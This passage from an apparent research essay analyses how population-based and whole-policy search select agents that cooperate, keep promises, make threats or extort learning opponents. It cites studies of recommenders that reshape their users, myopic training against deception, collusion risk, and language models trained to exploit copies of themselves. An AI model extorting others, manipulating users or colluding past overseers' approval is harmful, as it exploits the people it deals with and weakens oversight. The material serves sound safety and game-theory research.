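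Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. With N learners and N copies, the learners rotate through the copies in a fixed order, so if N is larger than T, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner then inherits its state from the learner that was there before it. If that learner cooperates with probability p′, the expected reward is

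p′ − p/2 − 1/2

Cooperating still lowers a learner's own reward by 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to a competitor. This lowers the cooperator's fitness relative to the rest of the population, and only relative fitness determines which learners are copied. The highest and lowest rewards are also no longer balanced. A learner earns the highest reward, 1/2, with probability p′(1 − p) and the lowest, −1, with probability (1 − p′)p, so cooperators are now less likely to get the highest reward and more likely to get the lowest.

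Swapping brought both unit tests back to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of 10 with T = 1, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. None of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time. Chance probably plays a part in the exception, because replacing two of ten learners after every step soon fills the population with copies of one learner, which may happen to be a cooperator. Once all the learners are copies, a neighbour also leaves much the same state as a learner would have left for itself.

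Someone who wants learners to one-box should check that the training software doesn't swap contexts by accident. Assigning each learner to whichever simulator is free next has the same effect as swapping, because the learner's reputation stays with the old simulator and passes to the next learner there. To prevent this, each learner should either keep its own environment or take its history with it when it moves.

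### The recommender experiment

The last experiment uses a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender estimates how likely the user is to click each type of article, and it picks the type to put on top at random, in proportion to those estimates. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the top article, and their interest in its topic grows. If a user type's interest in the article is 0.5, one visit raises its odds of returning, relative to any other user type, by about 1.5%. Popular user types therefore become more common, and after a few hundred steps the audience typically consists of a single type.

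The recommender was a small neural network trained by gradient descent. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds for both. The outer loop compared learners by accuracy every 10 steps and copied them without adjusting any hyperparameters. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests changed more in total.

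A recommender that learns sooner also starts influencing its users sooner, so Krueger and colleagues compared how much users changed at equal accuracy. Users changed less under population-based training than under ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive to influence users.

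Another possible explanation is that the outer loop copies recommenders whose audiences happened to narrow early, since they have an easier task and score higher. These recommenders need not have caused the narrowing. Comparing at equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because narrowing itself raises accuracy. The unit tests are better evidence, since their incentive is known exactly and the controls isolate how learners learn to respond to it.

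Context swapping didn't help on the recommendation site. It had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far the audience changed when used with population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning when used without it. Krueger and colleagues believe the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site become different over time, so a good recommendation on one is a poor one on another. By contrast, all copies in the prisoner's dilemma follow the same rules and differ only in the last move. The results also depended on the settings, and held when the audience started out roughly even and its make-up changed faster than its interests.

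### When a designer wants this sensitivity

Krueger and colleagues conclude that choosing a learning algorithm is part of specifying the task. The performance measure defines the goal, and the algorithm helps determine how it is achieved. An earlier workshop abstract by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, says that meta-learning (an outer loop that tunes a learner) can create a hidden incentive. The later wording, that meta-learning reveals one, fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because the payoff table includes the reward for cooperating with or without meta-learning.

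A designer may want short-sighted agents for safety. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats deception during training as giving up reward now for more reward later, and looks for agents that never make such trades. Its example is a button that gives 1 in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. The ideal agent would always press it, would defect against copies of itself, and would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A commenter on the essay expects policy-gradient training to push reward-seeking agents toward this behavior, but warns that selection between whole policies, as in population-based training, might lead to collusion. By the lag formula, the button gives a stronger incentive to give up reward now than the prisoner's dilemma does. An outer loop that added up the rewards of just two consecutive episodes would select agents that don't press it.

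Short-sighted agents need some other source of foresight to be useful. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how much it improves future prospects. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learns to cooperate if the overseer awards more than 1/2 for cooperating, and to defect if the overseer awards less. The agent has no reason to learn long-range strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, since they bring no extra approval. A population-based outer loop around this training could undo this protection, because it would again credit agents with the later effects of their actions.

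Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to want agents that care only about the return credited to their current action. Such an agent could hardly seize control with a single action, and collusion between its separate actions might be harder. Developers could train it with the approval method, then set the approval term to zero for real work. If each action's return then equals the reward for the whole episode, the agent should normally do as well as one that cares about the episode. However, Redwood Research considers the arguments that collusion would be difficult fragile, so it doesn't take much reassurance from them.

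The opposite choice makes sense when other people or programs respond to the policy and the designer is content for the agent to influence them. For example, a delivery robot that is known to give way may gain more from pedestrians' cooperation over a month than it loses in time by giving way each day. If the agent's present actions cause the later benefits, giving the inner learner a longer horizon is simpler and more dependable than adding an outer loop. Selection between policies is worthwhile when the response comes before the action, or when the inner learner can't trace a benefit back to the action that caused it.

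It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Nobody appears to have repeated the unit tests with language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* uses populations of 8 and 16, and the effect was weakest in small populations. Its networks also start from a trained model, so the populations might contain almost no cooperators to copy, or only cooperators. Anyone running such a population can train it twice, once with fixed environments and once with context swapping. If the copies of the environment stay alike, a difference in behaviour between the runs indicates that selection is rewarding learners for the states they left for themselves.

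## Promises and threats that whole-policy search selects

A one-boxer gives up a small sure gain. Some policies require more than that, such as paying for a service already received or punishing an attack already suffered, when doing so brings nothing in return. Such a policy can still be beneficial if other parties respond to it beforehand. Below, the predictor predicts each candidate correctly unless otherwise stated.

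### A promise

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in the desert without money. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her on arrival. Once he is in town, he no longer needs her.

Let p be the probability that the hitchhiker would pay, V the value of being rescued and c the payment. If the driver rescues him with probability p, he pays with probability p², and the expected return is

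J(p) = pV − p²c

The slope of the return with respect to p is V − 2pc. With V = 10 and c = 1, the return rises from 0 for a man who never pays to 9 for one who always pays, so an evolution strategy climbs until the policy always pays.

The slope has the same two parts as in Newcomb's problem. The direct part is −pc, because paying after the rescue only loses money. The predictor's part is V − pc. A learner that assigns values to single actions follows the direct part. It learns that not paying saves 1, so it stops paying, and soon nobody rescues it.

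If the payment is more than half the value of the rescue, the search settles on a policy that pays only some of the time. With V = 10 and c = 8, the return peaks at p = 0.625, where it is 3.1, compared with 2 for always paying. The driver's decision and the payment are separate random draws here, so the hitchhiker is sometimes rescued without paying.

A driver who responds only partly to the candidate produces partial honesty too. Suppose a share w of her judgement follows the candidate and the rest follows the centre of the search. The search then settles at

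p = wV / (c(1 + w))

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. With V = 10 and c = 1, a response weight of 0.05 leads to paying 48% of the time, and anything above 1/9 leads to always paying. In Newcomb's problem the same arrangement gave either full one-boxing or none. The difference is that a hitchhiker who seldom pays is seldom rescued, so he rarely faces the cost of paying.

### A threat that small steps abandon

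Now suppose that an attacker reads the probability r that the agent would retaliate, and attacks with probability 1 − r. An attack costs the agent L, and retaliating costs it a further k without undoing the damage. The expected return is

J(r) = −(1 − r)(L + rk)

With L = 1 and k = 4, it looks like this:

| r | Return | Direct part of slope | Attacker's part | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
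| 0.375 | −1.56 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that always retaliates does best, and it never has to carry out the threat. But an agent that retaliates occasionally does worse than one that never does, because it still suffers most of the attacks and is also hurt by its own reprisals. A search that takes small steps from any r below 0.375 therefore moves toward never retaliating. This valley in the payoff exists whenever retaliating hurts the agent more than the attack does (k > L).

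The promise had no such valley because the losses from keeping it grow as more drivers believe it. A reliable hitchhiker has to keep its promise on every trip, while a reliable retaliator rarely has to carry out its threat because attackers leave it alone. The retaliator loses the most at the beginning, when few attackers believe the threat.

Wide noise can carry a search across the dip in return between never retaliating and retaliating often. Let r be a sigmoid of one parameter θ, as before, and start at θ = −2, where r is 12%. The slope of the smoothed return is −0.14 with σ = 1 and −0.02 with σ = 2. It turns positive at a σ of about 2.3 and reaches +0.03 with σ = 3, where 15% of the candidates retaliate more than three-quarters of the time and so beat a policy that never retaliates. This slope is small compared with its sampling error, and even with exact returns, the estimate needs about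 50 mirrored pairs to be twice its standard error.

A genetic algorithm needs one large mutation, because a child of a parent at θ = −2 has to land above r = 0.75 to outscore relatives that never retaliate. If mutations have a standard deviation of 2 in θ, about one child in 16 lands there, compared with about one in 1,000 for a standard deviation of 1 and about three in ten billion for 0.5. The required mutation grows over time, since selection moves the population towards r = 0. Starting from a policy that already retaliates more than 37.5% of the time is much easier than either remedy, if the designer has one and wants the threat.

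### Threats that nobody tests

At r = 1 the slope is 5, although no attack ever takes place. It exists only because the attacker reads the policy. An attacker that relies on past behaviour gets no new evidence while it is deterred. If it has stopped attacking because of an old record, candidates that would retaliate earn the same return as candidates that wouldn't, so the search does nothing to keep r from drifting.

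The rest of the task still moves the parameters at random. With z-scored returns, 30 candidates and a learning rate of 0.5, the drift formula from Hoy and colleagues implies that a single parameter that doesn't affect the return typically drifts a distance of 5 in 3,000 generations. That could take θ from 5 to 0, and r from 99.3% to 50%. Weight decay is more predictable. If it shrinks θ by 0.1% per generation, r falls to 92% after about 700 generations and 56% after 3,000. The return doesn't change until an attacker makes an attempt.

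Occasional tests can make this worse. Suppose attackers strike in 1% of rounds regardless of the record, and a candidate's response affects only how they treat later candidates. Retaliating then lowers the present candidate's payoff by 4 and benefits only its successors, so the slope in r is −0.04. The search now selects against the threat, whereas without the tests it only let the threat drift.

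The remedy is to give each candidate a fresh record and let it earn its own deterrence. Suppose an attacker strikes a new candidate in every round until it retaliates once, and then leaves it alone. Over an evaluation of H rounds, the expected return is

−[1 − (1 − r)^H] · (L/r + k)

Over an evaluation of H rounds, a candidate that never retaliates loses H. One that always retaliates loses 5, because it suffers one attack and carries out one reprisal. Always retaliating is therefore better if the evaluation lasts more than five rounds. If it lasts more than nine, return increases with r even at r = 0, so there is no valley to cross and small steps are enough.

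A record also has to come from comparable situations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play simulated nuclear crises and compared their signals with their actions. Over 21 games, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than its signals 70% of the time at middle levels. An opponent that judged Claude by its low-stakes record would have badly misjudged how it would respond to a serious challenge.

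### Scoring a policy against an opponent that learns

The experiments closest to these calculations replace the predictor with another learner. They belong to a field called *opponent shaping*, in which a player chooses its behaviour to influence what the other player learns. The usual test is an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two ordinary learners normally end up defecting.

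*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) has the simplest set-up. The policy under test consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. It stays fixed while a new opponent with random initial parameters takes 50 gradient steps to improve its own play. The policy's score is its total return over those 50 steps.

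Balaguer and colleagues optimised this score in two ways, by differentiating through the opponent's learning and by using an evolution strategy with σ = 1 and 256 candidates per update. The evolution strategy drew each candidate's noise before the opponent started learning and kept it fixed until the end, so every opponent adapted to the candidate being scored. In 12 two-player games, both versions matched the best of several standard strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, they clearly beat all of them, including tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

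*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) went further by letting the policy change while the opponent learns. The method, M-FOS, trains a *meta-policy*, a small neural network that takes both players' latest policies as input and outputs the policy to play next. The opponent then updates its own policy, and the cycle repeats 100 times. The score is the total return over the sequence.

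They trained the meta-policy in two ways. One was a genetic algorithm with a population of 2,048, a mutation noise scale of 2.0 and one elite. The other was PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The main results give whichever did better, and the appendix separates them. Each cell below shows M-FOS's return per round, followed by the opponent's:

| Game and opponent | PPO | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
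| Prisoner's dilemma, naive learner | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.75 / −1.69 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS | −1.01 / −1.01 | not reported |
| Chicken, naive learner | 0.97 / −1.03 | 0.97 / −1.03 |
| Chicken, LOLA | −0.94 / 0.87 | −0.94 / 0.91 |
| Chicken, M-FOS | −0.01 / −0.01 | not reported |

A naive learner follows its own gradient as if the other player's policy were fixed. LOLA, an earlier shaping method, accounts for how its own policy will change the opponent's next learning step. PPO exploited the naive learner more than the genetic algorithm did, but only the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA, which Lu and colleagues present as a first. PPO cooperated with LOLA instead.

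PPO normally scores single actions, yet it succeeds here because each action of the meta-policy is a complete policy for the next stretch of play. PPO's exploration noise therefore changes that whole policy before play begins, much as parameter noise would.

The self-play results come only from PPO and needed a special schedule, in which each M-FOS agent trained at first against naive learners and then more and more often against another M-FOS agent. The final policies were close to tit-for-tat. There is no corresponding evidence for the genetic algorithm.

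### Extortion

Against a naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then switches between defecting and a policy close to *extortion*. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can extort another with a fixed strategy, which ties their scores together so that the extorter gets the larger share of every gain, while the other player's best reply is still to cooperate.

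With these payoffs, one family of such strategies is easy to work out. The extorter cooperates with probability q if the opponent cooperated in the last round, and never otherwise. If the opponent cooperates a share y of the time, the extorter does so a share qy of the time. The long-run average returns are

Extorter: −2 + (2 − q)y

Opponent: −2 + (2q − 1)y

When q is above ½, the opponent gains from every increase in y, so its best reply is to always cooperate. At q = 0.8, the opponent then gets −1.4 and the extorter −0.8, which are gains of 0.6 and 1.2 over mutual defection. At q = 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat, which splits the gains equally.

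The strategy combines a promise with a threat. It gives up some of its own return to reward cooperation, it punishes defection, and it gains because the opponent adapts to both. As q varies, the extorter's return has a jump like the one in the threshold predictor. The return is −q when q is above ½ and −2 when q is below, so the best policy lies just above ½. Noise pushes the search further from this edge. With σ = 0.1 in q, the search settles at about 0.69 and leaves the opponent with −1.62, whereas noiseless extortion would leave it with barely more than −2.

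Lu and colleagues tested this more directly with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays the best reply it can find in a thousand gradient steps. M-FOS scored −0.71 against it. The two players' scores lay almost on a straight line that favoured M-FOS, which is characteristic of an extortion strategy.

### Whether extortion needs zeroth-order search

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS to a single recurrent network, Shaper, which carries its memory from one episode to the next, and trained it with an evolution strategy. For the prisoner's dilemma, they used 1,000 candidates per generation and let σ shrink from 0.04 to 0.01, which takes about 1,400 of the 5,000 generations at their decay rate.

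In a version of the game with 100 rounds per episode, Shaper earned −0.1 per round and the learner facing it earned −2.8. In the same test, M-FOS earned −0.6 and the fixed policy from *The Good Shepherd* earned −1.0. Khan and colleagues also built a grid world in which players collect coins that determine how they play a prisoner's dilemma when they meet. In the grid world, M-FOS earned 15.5 per episode when trained with an evolution strategy and 7.4 with PPO. Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary methods work over such long horizons.

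Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) overturned that conclusion in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They traced the problem to how earlier gradient methods assigned credit. A learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and updates on all of them together. With B games, one action in one game shifts that update by only about 1/B, but the shift affects the later rounds of all B games. The M-FOS gradient gives too much weight to the current episode and loses this small signal. Meulemans and colleagues derived an unbiased gradient that adds up the later effects across the batch.

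With the corrected gradient, agents first coaxed naive learners into cooperating, then exploited them towards the end. Agents with the same network but the M-FOS gradient defected from the start. These results show that extortion doesn't require zeroth-order search. An evolution strategy avoids the credit-assignment problem because it gives the whole network one score for the whole sequence. The experiments didn't compare the corrected gradient with an evolution strategy, so they don't show which learns faster.

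Other gradient methods have reached similar behaviour. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, changed the policy gradient so that an agent favours actions that are good for an opponent with whom its past dealings went well, and disfavours them after bad dealings. Their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. (A later attempt by another group to reproduce this result, partly from rebuilt code, failed on all six runs.)

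Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to shape another copy of itself. Both learned with PPO, but the shaper updated only after the opponent had updated five times. In a prisoner's dilemma, two naive models earned 1 each, while the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. In Chicken, two naive models averaged 2 each, while the shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01.

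*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) does without the separate slow learner. The agents played half of their games against simple random strategies, which taught them to work out an opponent's strategy during play and adapt to it. Adapting in this way made them open to extortion. A new agent trained against a frozen one learned to extort it, and two extorters trained against each other learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the random strategies, the agents learned to defect.

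### Whether a learning opponent is a predictor

Unlike a predictor, which responds before the agent acts, a learner responds to what the agent has already done. Shaping a learner is therefore an ordinary problem with delayed rewards, as it is with a lagging predictor. Any method that counts rewards far enough into the future can learn to do it, as the gradient methods above did. On this view, the experiments reveal little about Newcomb's problem or the hitchhiker.

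The objection is right about much of this work, and the scores help show where. An opponent that always plays its best reply can guarantee itself −2 in the prisoner's dilemma by defecting, which limits the other player to −0.5. Shaper scored −0.1, above that limit, and its opponent scored −2.8, far below the guarantee. Such scores depend on the learner being slow or confused. The same is true in matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. No policy can average more than 0 against an opponent that has read it and replies as well as possible, yet M-FOS averaged 0.20 and Shaper 0.9 against naive learners. The fixed policy from *The Good Shepherd* scored exactly 0 in Khan and colleagues' tests.

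In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that changes the agent's policy after every match. By the end of 50 matches in the prisoner's dilemma, a naive opponent cooperated in 93% of rounds and the agent in only 16%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match on, the opponent cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on the agent changing its policy, not on a standing commitment.

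The objection applies less to two of the set-ups. The opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy before replying is a full predictor, and M-FOS still extorted it. The fixed policies in *The Good Shepherd* face something close to a predictor. If an opponent needs 10 of its 50 learning steps to settle on its best reply, the policy spends the remaining 40 earning what it would earn against a predictor that had read it, which is roughly a response weight of 0.8. A fixed policy can gain from a promise or a threat, but it can't adjust its play to exploit a learner's momentary weakness.

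None of these studies includes a one-shot commitment like the hitchhiker's, where the other party acts once and the agent then has to follow through at a loss. The argument that whole-policy search selects such commitments rests on the arithmetic and on the general result that this kind of search optimizes the return, including the effect of the predictor's response.

### When two committed policies meet

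A player who makes a threat loses nothing by it as long as the other side yields. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version Lu and colleagues used, a driver who goes straight against one who swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both swerve, they get 0, and if both go straight, they lose 100 each.

A policy that always goes straight earns 1 against any opponent that reads it and sensibly swerves. If a share y of opponents also always go straight and the rest swerve, going straight earns (1 − y) − 100y and swerving earns −y, so going straight is better only if y is below 1%. A search that trains only against opponents that swerve never encounters the −100 payoff that results when both go straight.

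LOLA tends to go straight early to make the opponent swerve, which works against most learners. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, so they must have crashed in about 86% of rounds. M-FOS gave way to LOLA because each M-FOS run began from a random policy and LOLA committed to going straight first. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. These scores add up to −1, which implies a crash in about one round in 200.

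In milder versions of the game, crashes are less harmful but can be just as frequent. In a tournament run by Lee and colleagues, players scored 3 each if both swerved and nothing if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player scored 1 and the other scored 4. M-FOS and Shaper, which had trained only against naive learners, each averaged about 3.9 against a naive learner. Against each other they averaged 0.06 and 0.26, which implies a crash in at least 93% of rounds. Overall, the naive learner came second of seven, and M-FOS came last.

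Clashes also appear in the prisoner's dilemma, where Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents that looked many learning steps ahead did badly against each other because both tried to extort. In the grid world from Khan and colleagues, the fixed policy earned 16.2 per episode against a naive learner but exactly 0 against a copy of itself. Players there earn rewards only when they interact, so the two copies probably never interacted. Two Shaper agents, which can change their play during the encounter, earned 16.5 each.

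Training can include opponents that discourage extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents that had learned to extort became cooperative when they then trained against each other. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents defected. The naive learners made it worthwhile to stop defecting, and the other learning-aware agents made extortion unprofitable.

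For Chicken, the effect of mixing opponents is easy to calculate. Let t be the probability of going straight. In the version with the costly crash, an opponent that reads t swerves as soon as t exceeds 1%, because the small risk of losing 100 outweighs the gain of 1. The candidate then earns t. Against a copy of itself it earns −100t². If a share y of its opponents are copies and the others read t, the expected return above the 1% threshold is

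(1 − y)t − 100yt²

When none of the opponents are copies, the best policy always goes straight. When 1% are copies, it goes straight about half the time, and when 10% are, only 4.5% of the time. When half are copies, it goes straight just over 1% of the time, which is still enough to make the readers swerve. The search would replace a firm commitment to go straight with a small random risk of doing so. *AI Arms and Influence* notes that the strategist Thomas Schelling also thought seeming unpredictable could make an opponent back down.

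A commitment can also depend on the other player's commitment. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes stable if each player commits to cooperating provided that the other has committed to the same. The players must then reveal their commitments or their source code, which may be impractical between separate organisations. This is easier in a simulated environment, because a program that already loads the candidate into the predictor can also show it to the other player.
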